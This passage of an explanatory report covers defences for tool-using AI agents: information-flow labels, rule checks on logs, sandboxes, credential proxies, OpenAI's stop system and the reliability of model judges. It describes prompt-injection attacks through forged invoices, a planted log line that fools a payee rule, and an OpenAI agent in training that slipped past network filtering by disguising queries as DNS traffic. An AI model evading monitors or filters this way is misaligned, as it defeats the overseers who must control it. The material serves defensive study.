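Label checks stopped every attack but also prevented the ordinary agent from completing most banking and Slack tasks. FIDES recovered part of the loss, except in travel, where the model often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that a CaMeL variant tended to reduce task completion less as models improved, so the GPT-4o figures probably overstate the loss with current models.

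No attacks succeeded, but that result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company can't know which fields future attacks will use, so it has to decide for itself whether to trust, say, the text of a calendar invitation.

### Fewer requests for approval

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to comparisons with an unprotected agent, because in practice such an agent has to ask a person before it does anything consequential. They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3% of the tasks without asking, while FIDES, which asked only when a call failed the label check, completed 50.1%.

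Their own system, PRUDENTIA, completed 59.1%. It builds on FIDES but gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, so the model can avoid steps that would fail. The model has to explain why it needs to open an untrusted variable and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement lets the agent do all ten, whereas FIDES would need ten approvals. But if an attacker has added an eleventh task and the user overlooks it, the endorsement covers that too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will notice and stop attacks, which seems optimistic given how few dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked.

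### Labels that spread too far or disappear

The most common objection to information-flow control is that restrictions spread until the agent can do very little. FIDES can't determine which parts of a model's input influenced its answer, so it gives the answer the strictest combination of all the labels in the context. If a user asks the email assistant to pay the gardener after it has read her inbox directly, FIDES treats the payment as untrusted even if no email mentioned the gardener.

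*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested how often this happens. In 140 scenarios, untrusted data was present but did not influence the agent's action. FIDES wrongly flagged 94 of them, while the paper's own system, NeuroTaint, flagged one. In another 40 scenarios, untrusted data affected the action only indirectly, by changing what the agent decided to do. FIDES caught 17 of these and NeuroTaint caught 37. The same team built NeuroTaint and the scenarios, which may favour its system, but the results suggest that FIDES's labels can be too broad and incomplete.

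Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE, a 2026 system that restricts fewer values. It allows a sensitive argument, such as a payee, only if the value traces back to the user. ROPE reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points and kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of task. Ma led the work on both ROPE and the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Labels can also disappear. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), a value loses its label once it enters a model's conversation, for example when a program prints it. The paper's system, TACIT, has agents write programs in the language Scala and keeps secret content in a wrapper that the agent can pass on but not open. The compiler checks each program before it runs. Agents can also define their own functions, which CaMeL's restricted Python does not allow. *CaMeLoT* keeps CaMeL's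 design but adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan in advance. None of these systems prevents an agent from dropping a label when it passes text to another agent, a problem that Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated with three CaMeL agents.

### Who decides when data may be released

Secrecy labels need exceptions. A user applying for a mortgage, for example, has to send her bank statements to a lender that the labels don't list as a permitted reader. Information-flow researchers call such a release declassification. One solution is to treat a direct instruction from the user as permission, because no untrusted text influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues' integrity policy does this when used without their secrecy policy.

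Kolluri and colleagues designed PRUDENTIA so that users cannot remove a secrecy label. Whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, so they prefer to have the system ask the user about each call. She can then approve sending the statements to the lender without allowing the assistant to include them in later emails to other people, but she has to answer more requests.

Somebody also has to assign the initial labels. Costa and colleagues inferred the permitted readers of an email from its sender and recipients, although the sender may have shared the same information more widely. They suggest that a company could mark a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injected instructions in it, but warn that this could weaken the guarantees. If the classifier missed an injected instruction, the document would pass every later integrity check.

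Policies also need maintenance. Each tool in CaMeL has its own policy, written as a Python function, and Tallam and Miller expect these functions to become inconsistent in a company with hundreds of tools. Under their proposal, read-only actions would need only a basic check, and changes to the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if they involved untrusted data. Emails and transfers would need full checks and an approval that requires more than a password. Tallam and Miller work for a security company and did not test the scheme on CaMeL.

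### Plans that depend on untrusted text

CaMeL can write a program for a request such as "pay the plumber's invoice" before it reads the invoice. The program opens the email, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the transfer. The account number is untrusted, so a strict policy would block the transfer or ask the user.

A request such as "do everything on my to-do list" is different, because the planning model can't write the program until it has the contents of the list. Costa and colleagues classify 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks as dependent on data in this way, compared with 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of the resulting actions by design.

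Unprotected agents are also most vulnerable on these tasks. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, and at most 63.9% of the time when the user named the action. Information-flow control therefore blocks some tasks that the agent couldn't do safely. A company that needs such a task done can restrict who may edit the to-do list, or have a person read the list first.

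### Rules about history need trustworthy records

Provenance can also come from a log of earlier tool calls. A rule might allow a transfer only to someone the user has dealt with before. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested such rules on recorded runs without running an agent themselves. They wrote the rules in a temporal logic and used MonPoly, an existing program, to check logs against them. The rule for payees can be written as:

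□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ♦ known_payee(p))

The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some earlier time", so a transfer to any payee p requires that p already appeared in the account records.

The study began with five simpler rules, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting something or sending money. These rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo's recorded GPT-4o runs and 71.8% of 483 attacks from the STAC collection. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%), which Kekatos and colleagues consider too many for automatic blocking. AgentDojo's user gives one instruction at the start and has no chance to approve anything later, so the rules flagged nearly every action of these kinds.

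The payee rule was better at distinguishing attacks from ordinary payments. Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs with the same three calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the harmless run, the payee's account number appears among the past transactions, while in the attack it appears only in the text of an email.

But an attacker may be able to write to the record that the rule relies on. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run that named the attacker in the format of an account entry. In 94% of cases, the rule then treated the attacker as a known payee. They fixed this by accepting a payee only from the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made:

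| Rule for the banking tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Flagged runs that the planted line hid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any transfer without an earlier approval | 79.2% | 44% | Not applicable |
| Any transfer to a payee not named in earlier account data | 70.0% | 24% | 94% |
| The same, but only lookup results count | 70.0% | 24% | 0% |

Without the planted line, both versions of the payee rule gave identical results, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed the weakness. The false-alarm rates are imprecise because there were only 25 harmless banking runs. The study measured whether a rule would have flagged a run, but an agent might try something else after a refusal. The improved rule still fails if an attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup. It also accepts anyone who has paid the user before, so an attacker might qualify by sending her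 one cent.

### When the source is genuine but the value is wrong

Provenance labels can't show whether a value makes sense. Arunkumar and colleagues studied agents that schedule maintenance for machines such as jet engines. A program estimates from sensor data how many operating cycles an engine has left, and the agent orders repairs accordingly. If an attacker slightly alters the sensor readings, the program may report that a healthy engine has three cycles left. The estimate comes from the approved program and the agent is allowed to order repairs, so the order would pass a label check.

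The ConfGuard system uses the fact that engine wear is irreversible. An engine's remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. If the estimate was 80 cycles and the engine has since run for ten, the new estimate should be between 70 and 80. ConfGuard compares each estimate with the median of several recent ones, adjusted for use, so one false reading has little effect. If the difference exceeds a tolerance, it refers the case to a person. It also compares the urgency of the agent's repair order with the urgency that a fixed rule derives from the same estimate.

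Arunkumar and colleagues tested ConfGuard on 10,196 samples of NASA engine data, against an attacker who knew its thresholds. The attacker could make a healthy engine appear to need repair without detection in 4.6% of cases, down from 52.9%, and could hide a failing engine in none, down from 15.1%. ConfGuard referred 2.7% of unaltered samples to a person, below the researchers' 5% target. It did not stop injected instructions that left the urgency correct but changed other parts of the repair order.

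The email assistant could use a similar check on invoices. If the plumber usually charges about 200 euros and an invoice for 2,000 arrives from his real address, the assistant could refer it to the user. But no physical law limits the price of a repair, so the company would have to choose the threshold itself, and the check would sometimes delay a genuine bill.

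## The case for limiting what the agent can reach

A check on tool calls covers only the actions its designers thought of. The gate on the email assistant's transfer tool can enforce the daily cap exactly, but it has no effect if the assistant finds the user's bank password and pays through a web browser. Advocates of containment therefore limit what the agent can reach, so a bad decision does little damage even if nobody wrote a rule against it.

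Microsoft supports limiting what agents can reach. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* quotes the company's head of security, Hayete Gallot, as writing that frontier models "cannot be trusted". She attributes this to how models are trained, not to malice. Training them to get results can teach them to take shortcuts, and the training doesn't reflect each organisation's norms. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compares models to insiders, who have legitimate access but can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Microsoft sells containment products, so it benefits if customers agree.

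### What an agent inherits

According to Ableidinger (2026) in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*, an agent that runs on a laptop typically inherits whatever its user can access, as do the programs the agent starts. This access often includes the whole network connection, the file system and any credentials in memory.

Suppose the company gives the email assistant a tool that runs short Python programs, so it can read the many formats suppliers use for invoices. A forged invoice contains a hidden instruction to search the laptop for saved passwords and upload them to an outside website. If the model follows the instruction, the program it writes runs with all of the user's access. The assistant never calls send_email or transfer, so the rules on those tools don't apply.

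### Isolating files and processes

Isolation means running the agent's programs in a sandbox, like the one around Codex, with access only to what the task needs. The assistant's Python tool might read only one folder of invoices and write only to one temporary folder. The program from the forged invoice would then find no passwords. It also couldn't edit the file that stores the daily payment totals, so isolation protects the rule engine as well as the user.

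Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) provide this kind of isolation. According to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, Microsoft made them generally available on 7 October 2026. A developer lists the resources an agent may use in a configuration file, and the operating system enforces the list. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* adds that the agent can't change its own permissions. It describes four types of container:

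| Container | What it provides | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Restricted access to files and the network, with little delay | Windows 11, macOS and Linux |
| Session | A separate account, desktop and clipboard, for long tasks and graphical programs | Windows |
| WSL | A Linux environment for software development | Windows 11 |
| MicroVM | A small virtual machine that uses hardware features for stronger separation | Experimental |

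The choice between a process container and a virtual machine depends on the risk. A process container shares the operating system with the user's other programs, so a flaw in that system could let the agent escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which makes escape harder, but it uses more memory and takes more work to manage. A process container may be enough for an agent that only reads invoices, while the case for a virtual machine is stronger if the agent runs code from strangers.

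Several other companies build on MXC. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has integrated MXC into OpenShell to help developers deploy autonomous agents securely on Windows. GitHub Copilot's command-line version uses process isolation to limit what AI-generated code can access.

Developers often don't know in advance which files an agent needs, and an agent without a necessary file can't finish its task. MXC therefore has three modes. Enforcement mode blocks anything the configuration doesn't permit. Learning mode also records each attempt it blocks, while permissive mode records the attempts but allows them. A developer could run the assistant in permissive mode for a week and then write its permissions from the record. Someone still has to review the record, because it includes anything the agent opened without good reason.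 If the developer forgets to switch modes afterwards, MXC will keep logging violations without stopping them.

### A network with listed destinations

A network allowlist lets an agent connect only to named destinations. For the email assistant, these would be the company's mail server and the bank. If the forged invoice's program found a password, it still couldn't upload the password to the attacker's website, because the network software would refuse the connection whether or not it detected a password in the upload.

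The list also has to cover traffic that administrators tend to overlook, such as the queries computers constantly send to the domain name system (DNS), which converts website names into numerical addresses. In September 2026, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d'IA*, an OpenAI agent in training got past network filtering by disguising questions to an outside chatbot as DNS queries.

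An allowlist is also weak when a listed destination passes data on. The mail server will deliver a message to almost any address, so an assistant that can reach the server can still email a bank statement to a fraudster. Stopping that email requires a check on the recipient, such as the approved list in the rule engine. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026) likewise argues that agents' connections in general need controls on the information exchanged as well as on the destination.

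### Credentials the agent never sees

To make a payment, the assistant's software has to prove to the bank that it may use the account, usually with an access token, a long secret string that works like a password. If the agent can read the token in a file or in memory, an injected instruction can make the agent reveal it. The attacker can then make payments from their own computer, where the company's containers and rules don't apply.

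A credential proxy removes this possibility by keeping the token in a separate program. A payment would go through these steps:

1. The assistant's harness sends the proxy a payment request without a token.
2. The proxy checks that the request comes from the assistant and that its destination is the bank.
3. The proxy adds the token and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
4. The bank replies to the proxy, which removes any secrets from the reply and returns the rest.

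The assistant can use the token but can't copy it. An attacker who controls the model has to keep working through the proxy, where the company can log each request and cut off access. If the proxy is the only program with a token, it is also a good place to enforce the daily cap, because a payment that bypasses the proxy will fail at the bank.

However, a proxy that checks only the sender and the destination prevents theft of the token but is as easy to misuse as Hardy's compiler. It adds the company's authority to any request in the right format, including one that the model copied from a fraudulent email.

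### Permissions for one task

Most employees have standing permissions, which last until somebody removes them. An agent can work with much less, because each task needs only a few permissions for a short time. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) announced new Microsoft controls for agents, including one called Dynamic Permissions. As Help Net Security describes it, an agent receives only the authority an approved task requires, and that authority can shrink or expire as the task changes or ends. Company policy prevents the agent from gaining authority its user lacks, and high-impact actions can require verified human approval.

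Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* gives the example of an agent that analyses accounting documents. The agent starts with no standing permissions and gets access to the documents it needs, rather than everything the employee can open.

Suppose the user tells the email assistant, "Send last year's receipts to my accountant." The assistant could receive permission, for the next ten minutes, to read the receipts folder and email only the accountant's address. If one of the receipts contains an instruction to pay somebody, the assistant can't follow it because it has no permission to transfer money. If an attacker obtains the permission an hour later, it will have already expired.

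The protection depends on how the company translates requests into permissions. In this example, the user could select a folder and a contact on a form, and a program could set the permissions from those choices. If a language model chooses the permissions from the request instead, it may choose too many, and the system will enforce them all. A model that reads the receipts before choosing is also open to prompt injection. Limiting the agent to the user's own access helps little here, since the user may well be able to empty the account.

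### An identity for each agent

Task permissions work best if the agent has its own identity. When the assistant logs in as the user, the bank records every payment as hers, and an investigator can't tell her actions from the assistant's. To withdraw the assistant's access, she also has to change her password and enter the new one on all her devices.

Microsoft's identity service for agents, Entra Agent ID, gives each agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who uses or sponsors it. An employer can then block a risky agent without locking the employee out of her own account. The mail server and the bank could enforce the revocation rule by refusing the assistant's identity, so the rule would hold even if the model no longer had the instruction to stop.

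A company can restrict only the agents it knows about, and employees often install their own. Microsoft is therefore increasing the number of local agent types its security software can detect from 25 to 60, including Claude Code and Codex. Abdo explains that a company can give a detected agent an identity and apply policies to it, even if nobody had connected it to Microsoft's systems. Other types of agent could still run undetected with their users' full access.

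### Tightening limits while the agent works

An agent may have the right permissions at the start of a task and then read a malicious instruction. Microsoft reassesses the agent continuously and reduces its permissions if the risk rises. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) describes an agent that processes expense claims. After a prompt injection, the agent attempts something unrelated to expenses, and the system flags this as a risk.

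The response can vary with the risk. The system might let the agent read data but not write it, narrow the resources it can access, or require a person's approval for important actions. When the risk is high, it can isolate the agent or shut it down. The intermediate steps make false alarms less disruptive. If the system wrongly flags the email assistant, the assistant could still sort invoices and draft replies while the user checks what happened.

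AI agents that Microsoft calls Guardian Agents do part of this work. They investigate why a risk changed and recommend or apply restrictions, while people set the policies and the conditions for approval. Microsoft argues that security staff couldn't review every warning from thousands or hundreds of thousands of agents. But the design relies on a model's judgement again, which can be wrong. If the monitoring misses the attack, the assistant keeps the permissions it had.

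### A stop control

OpenAI's research teams now have a central stop control. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a system that tracks research workloads and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the procedure:

1. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, its code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. A job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe enough to run.
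2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to an inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system or a researcher has ordered a stop, Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engines refuse its further requests.

OpenAI puts its stop mechanism in its inference engines. Its researchers write their own experiment code and change it constantly, so a mechanism there could easily break. The company has far fewer inference engines, and every request for model output has to pass through one, in line with Anderson's requirement that a system must always invoke its reference monitor. Requests to an engine started without the check would bypass it, so OpenAI also runs scripts and agents that look for such engines.

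If Control Room goes down, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent answers that lets the engines avoid querying Control Room for every request. An engine can therefore keep using an approval briefly after someone withdraws it, the weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about in 1975. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

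Control Room covers research, while OpenAI has separate mechanisms to shut down the models behind ChatGPT and its developer service. No outside organisation has published a test of the 35-second figure. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used the system or how many of the stops were false alarms.

### What can happen before the stop

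Suppose the email assistant makes two tool calls a second and follows an injected instruction to pay 400 euros to each of 70 new accounts. It finishes in 35 seconds. Each payment is within the cap of 500 euros per recipient, but the total is 28,000 euros, and stopping the model afterwards doesn't bring any of it back. A gate that also capped total payments at 1,000 euros a day would allow the first two payments and refuse the rest.

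The 35 seconds also begin only when the stop order reaches Control Room. Before that, someone or something has to notice the problem and decide to act. In the September incident, OpenAI's staff received an alert within 15 minutes but took two and a half hours to shut down the run, according to Clubic. In August, OpenAI expected reviewers to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The table applies these times to the same imaginary agent, at two calls a second:

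| Period | Length | Possible tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Control Room's maximum delay after an order | 35 seconds | 70 |
| Time to the alert in September | 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| Reviewers' deadline for clearing an alert | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| Time to shut down the September run | 2.5 hours | 18,000 |

Control Room addresses the last of these delays by giving staff a reliable way to stop a job. In sufficiently serious cases, OpenAI also lets the model that monitors its agents order a stop without waiting for a person, which speeds up the decision. OpenAI estimated in August that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

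Cutting off the model may not end the activity either. CIOL notes that the underlying research program can keep running after Control Room revokes its authorisation, although it gets no more output from the model. If the email assistant had started a program that pays a list of accounts, that program could finish the list without the model. The company would also have to stop the program or have the credential proxy refuse its requests.

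### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations practise stopping their agents before giving them access to real systems. In a stand-down drill, staff order an agent to stop, then check that it has stopped acting and can no longer access anything. An agent's reply that it has stopped is not enough, because it may still be able to use its tools.

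Staff could set up a test account, have the email assistant start ten small payments, and revoke its access after the third. They would then look for payments that went through after the revocation and for emails still waiting in the outbox. They would also try using the assistant's old permissions, then restart its software to see whether that restored its access.

The article recommends that organisations run the drill on teams of agents too, since tests of single agents can miss what several do together. The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately. A successful drill shows only that the stop worked under the conditions of that test, so a company would need to repeat it whenever it adds a tool or changes how the agent runs.

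### The open letter of October 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other scientists published an open letter on 13 October 2026 about containing AI models capable of cyberattacks. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries. The letter asks organisations that develop, test or deploy such models to "immediately adopt high-assurance containment systems", beginning with air gapping, which means disconnecting the models from outside networks.

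The letter's signatories recommend air gapping only "in the short term", according to *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (Karadeglija, 2026). They also call for an international body to develop standards that would allow models more access, including to the internet. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

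CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the call. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. He disagrees with the signatories more about the scale of the danger than about containment, because an engineering failure in a sandbox is also a reason to build a better sandbox. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

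A columnist in Observer applies the letter's first recommendation to every company that uses such models, including those that connect agents to email and payment systems. Complete air gapping would make the email assistant useless, since it couldn't send or pay anything. But the company could still disconnect the Python tool that reads invoices, by running it in a container without network access and having it return only an amount and an account number. A malicious invoice could still produce a false amount or account number, but the program that opened it couldn't contact anyone.

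### A bad payment by a permitted route

Containment can't distinguish a good payment from a bad one when both use a route that the agent needs. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices, and one of them, for 400 euros, is forged. The assistant opens a folder it is allowed to read and contacts the bank, which is on its list of destinations. Its permission covers payments to suppliers and hasn't expired, and the proxy adds the correct token. The fraudster receives the money even though every containment mechanism works as designed.

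The company could narrow the permission to cover only payments to account numbers the user has confirmed. That would stop the forgery, but somebody would have to confirm each new supplier. The company would then be deciding which payments are acceptable, as it would with a rule engine or provenance labels.

Containment can still limit the loss. If the assistant can use only a separate account that holds 1,500 euros and has no overdraft, it can't lose more than 1,500 euros before someone adds money, whatever the model decides and whichever rule is missing. This is somewhat inconvenient for the user, because a larger bill has to wait until she tops up the account. A leak of personal data can't be capped this way. Once the assistant has sent her medical records to the wrong person, she can't limit how many people see them, so the company has to decide beforehand whether the assistant needs access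 to those records at all.

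## How often model judgement and pattern matching fail

If the email assistant needs the user's medical records, for example to send them to a new doctor, only a model or a text filter can check what each draft reveals. How well these checks protect the user depends on how often they miss a forbidden email and how often they block a permitted one.

### Models that rate their own actions

Models tend to be lenient with their own actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate how safe or correct various actions were. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In two other formats, it appeared as the model's own work, either earlier in the same reply or in the model's previous reply. The models often rated the same action more favourably in these two formats.

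The researchers could check the ratings of computer code against test results. In a new conversation, the model rated a randomly chosen working change above a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the change was in the model's previous reply and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure change that they had written after a prompt injection. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

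More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so the cause seems to be where the action appears in the conversation. When a model rated another model's code in the same formats, its ratings were as accurate as in the baseline. Developers can easily overlook the problem because they usually test a judge on a fixed set of examples from other sources.

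Khullar and colleagues found that moving the action into a new conversation largely avoids the bias. They used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long sessions is unknown. For the email assistant, the harness should copy the draft, the recipient and the rule into a new conversation. Asking "Does this email break the rule?" straight after the assistant writes it would use less compute, but the answer would be less reliable.

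### Judges that read the same text as the agent

A separate judge avoids this bias but may read the same misleading text as the agent. If a forged invoice states that the user has already approved the payment, the judge may also treat the payment as approved. Ray found that changing only the text shown to a judge, not the action itself, could raise the miss rate of most judges tested. The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* concludes that a model can't be the enforcement mechanism, because the text it inspects can change its decision.

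Developers can withhold text that an attacker could have written from the judge, as Anthropic does with tool results in Claude Code's auto mode. But the judge then can't check some evidence, such as whether a payment's amount and account number match the invoice. One solution is for code to label the account number as coming from an email without showing the judge the email, so the attacker can't address the judge directly.

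### The same case, a different answer

A judge's answer can also depend on how the company words its policy. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using recorded agent runs from two safety benchmarks. They used four small, inexpensive models of the kind companies often choose as judges, and later added GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model. Each judge assessed every run three times with identical instructions, at the setting that minimises randomness, then assessed it under reworded policies that three people had confirmed were equivalent to the original.

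The table gives the share of verdicts that differed between identical runs, and the additional share that differed when the wording changed. A negative figure means rewording changed fewer verdicts than repetition did.

| Judge | Identical instructions | Extra changes when exceptions moved to the front | Extra changes, average of three kinds of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
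| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

The judges did follow the policy. When the researchers replaced a strict version with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. But irrelevant details such as version numbers also changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts. A company that tidies the wording of its rule on personal data may therefore change which emails go out, so it should test the judge again after every edit.

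Other studies have found similar instability in judges that assess text. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two equivalent instructions. On all four types of task, the judges were less consistent when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of a judge's outcomes changed when the same comparison ran again. The judge compared answers from two closely matched models, so many cases were nearly ties. A check on clearly forbidden actions would probably be more stable, but borderline emails are more like those near-ties. If the assistant proposes a borderline email again after a refusal, the judge may allow it, so the harness should remember refusals.

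Model judges also disagree with each other about agents' work. *TensorBench* (2026) had models check recorded coding runs for problems such as tests that don't really test anything. Their agreement was only 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### One effect, many forms

Pattern matching is consistent, but it can miss an action that has the same effect in a different form. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, found that 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands didn't fully block the operations they targeted, and that a repair would take 217 more commands on average. Such a list can fail even without an attacker, since an agent may choose an unlisted command simply because it suits the task. Similarly, a filter that looks for "date of birth" will miss "she turns 60 on Friday".

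Text checks can also cause many false alarms. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an automatic checker reported 31 problems in messages from coding agents, and human review rejected all 31. *Parallax* (2026) tested a set of checks on 50 legitimate actions, and the strictest configuration blocked 18. Fourteen of these errors came from a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection in ordinary text. It classified harmless calls to send an email or delete a file as injections, with complete confidence.

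By default, Parallax sends those types of action to a language model, and with that setting it blocked none of the 50 legitimate actions. However, a system that wrongly blocks as many as 6% of legitimate actions could also block none in a sample of 50. A company that wants to confirm a false-alarm rate below 1% needs to test several hundred actions.

Ray found a similar mismatch with a version of Llama Guard, which Meta trained to detect harmful content. On a small set of tool calls, it caught 85% of violations and wrongly flagged 9% of permitted actions. On attackers' instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, it caught only 54%, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. An instruction to transfer money to a stranger may contain nothing that a content filter would flag as harmful.

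### A trade-off that no judge can beat

Better judges make fewer mistakes, but the information available to them limits how good they can become. Suppose a company has 100 forbidden and 1,000 permitted email drafts, and a judge gives each a high, middle or low risk score:

| Score | Forbidden drafts | Permitted drafts |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 20 |
| Middle | 30 | 180 |
| Low | 10 | 800 |

If the company blocks only the drafts with high scores, it misses 40% of forbidden drafts and blocks 2% of permitted ones. If it also blocks those with middle scores, it misses 10% and blocks 20%. If it blocks the high scores and a random half of the middle ones, it misses 25% and blocks 11%. It has to block every draft to catch all the forbidden ones. No other use of the scores does better, because the company already blocks the groups with the highest ratio of forbidden to permitted drafts first.

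Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show that the same limit holds for any fixed information *I*:

B*(β) = roc_I(β)

Here β is the highest miss rate the company will accept, and B*(β) is the lowest false-alarm rate any check can then achieve. The right-hand side is the curve of best possible results from that information, so no judge, combination of judges or other software that uses only that information can get below it.

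Most real judges do worse than the curve allows, so a more capable model can improve on a weaker one without new information, and two imperfect judges together can beat either alone. But no model can tell whether a draft's recipient is the patient's doctor if the text doesn't reveal it. The company has to supply that fact, for example from the user's contacts. Extra information never makes the best possible check worse, but a particular judge may use it badly.

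### Ray's comparison of 23 judges

Ray compared 23 judges on AgentDojo, including open models, commercial models and models built as guards. Each judge scored the same 132 instructions. Of these, 97 were users' tasks, which counted as permitted, and 35 were attackers' goals, which counted as forbidden. The judges saw only the instructions, without tool calls or earlier conversation.

Each judge's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen forbidden item as riskier than a randomly chosen permitted one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. The judges scored between 0.660 and 0.858. Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model from Google, scored 0.813, and no other judge was reliably better than it after correction for the number of comparisons. Only Llama-3.1-8B appeared worse, and only under one of two statistical corrections.

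This doesn't show that the other judges are equally good, because with so few items the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.1 or more in a typical comparison.

The labels may also understate how well the judges would do in practice. Whether an instruction is acceptable can depend on who gave it, and the judges didn't have that information. Models from seven companies agreed with each other more than with the labels. This suggests that some of the error came from the missing information, although a weakness shared by the models would produce the same pattern.

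### A guarantee that blocks everything

Conformal calibration, the method Ray used to set thresholds, can guarantee that a judge misses no more than a chosen share of forbidden actions, such as 5%. A company collects *n* examples of forbidden actions, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. It takes the score at position (n + 1) × δ, rounded down, where δ is the target miss rate. The gate then blocks every action with that score or higher. If the position is zero, the gate blocks every action.

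Ray calibrated each split of the data with 17 or 18 forbidden items. The calculation adds one to that count, multiplies by the target rate and rounds down, which gives zero at a 5% target. All 23 judges therefore met the target by blocking every action. A company needs at least 19 forbidden examples to allow any action at a 5% target, and at least 99 at a 1% target.

At a target miss rate of 10%, the position is 1, so the threshold is the lowest score of any forbidden example. If the judge scores even one of those examples as harmless, the threshold drops and the gate blocks most legitimate work. At this setting, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of forbidden items but blocked 78% of permitted ones. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% on average, but the true rate could have been as high as 26.4%, so Ray didn't treat the target as confirmed.

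Ray tested each judge against four target miss rates, which gave 92 results. In 24 of them, the gate blocked everything. In another 26, the miss rate was within the target even after allowing for uncertainty. The other 42 met the target on average, but the sample was too small to confirm it.

The guarantee also holds only if future violations resemble the calibration examples. If the company calibrates its judge on accidental leaks and then faces a forger, it no longer knows what share of violations the judge misses.

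### What the agent does after a refusal

Most tests of judges use recorded actions, so they don't show how a live agent reacts when the judge refuses an action. The agent may stop, ask the user or try another forbidden action. Ray proves that two agents that behave identically without a gate can need different amounts of blocking to stay safe, even with the same judge. No amount of recorded data can therefore show how much blocking a company's agent needs.

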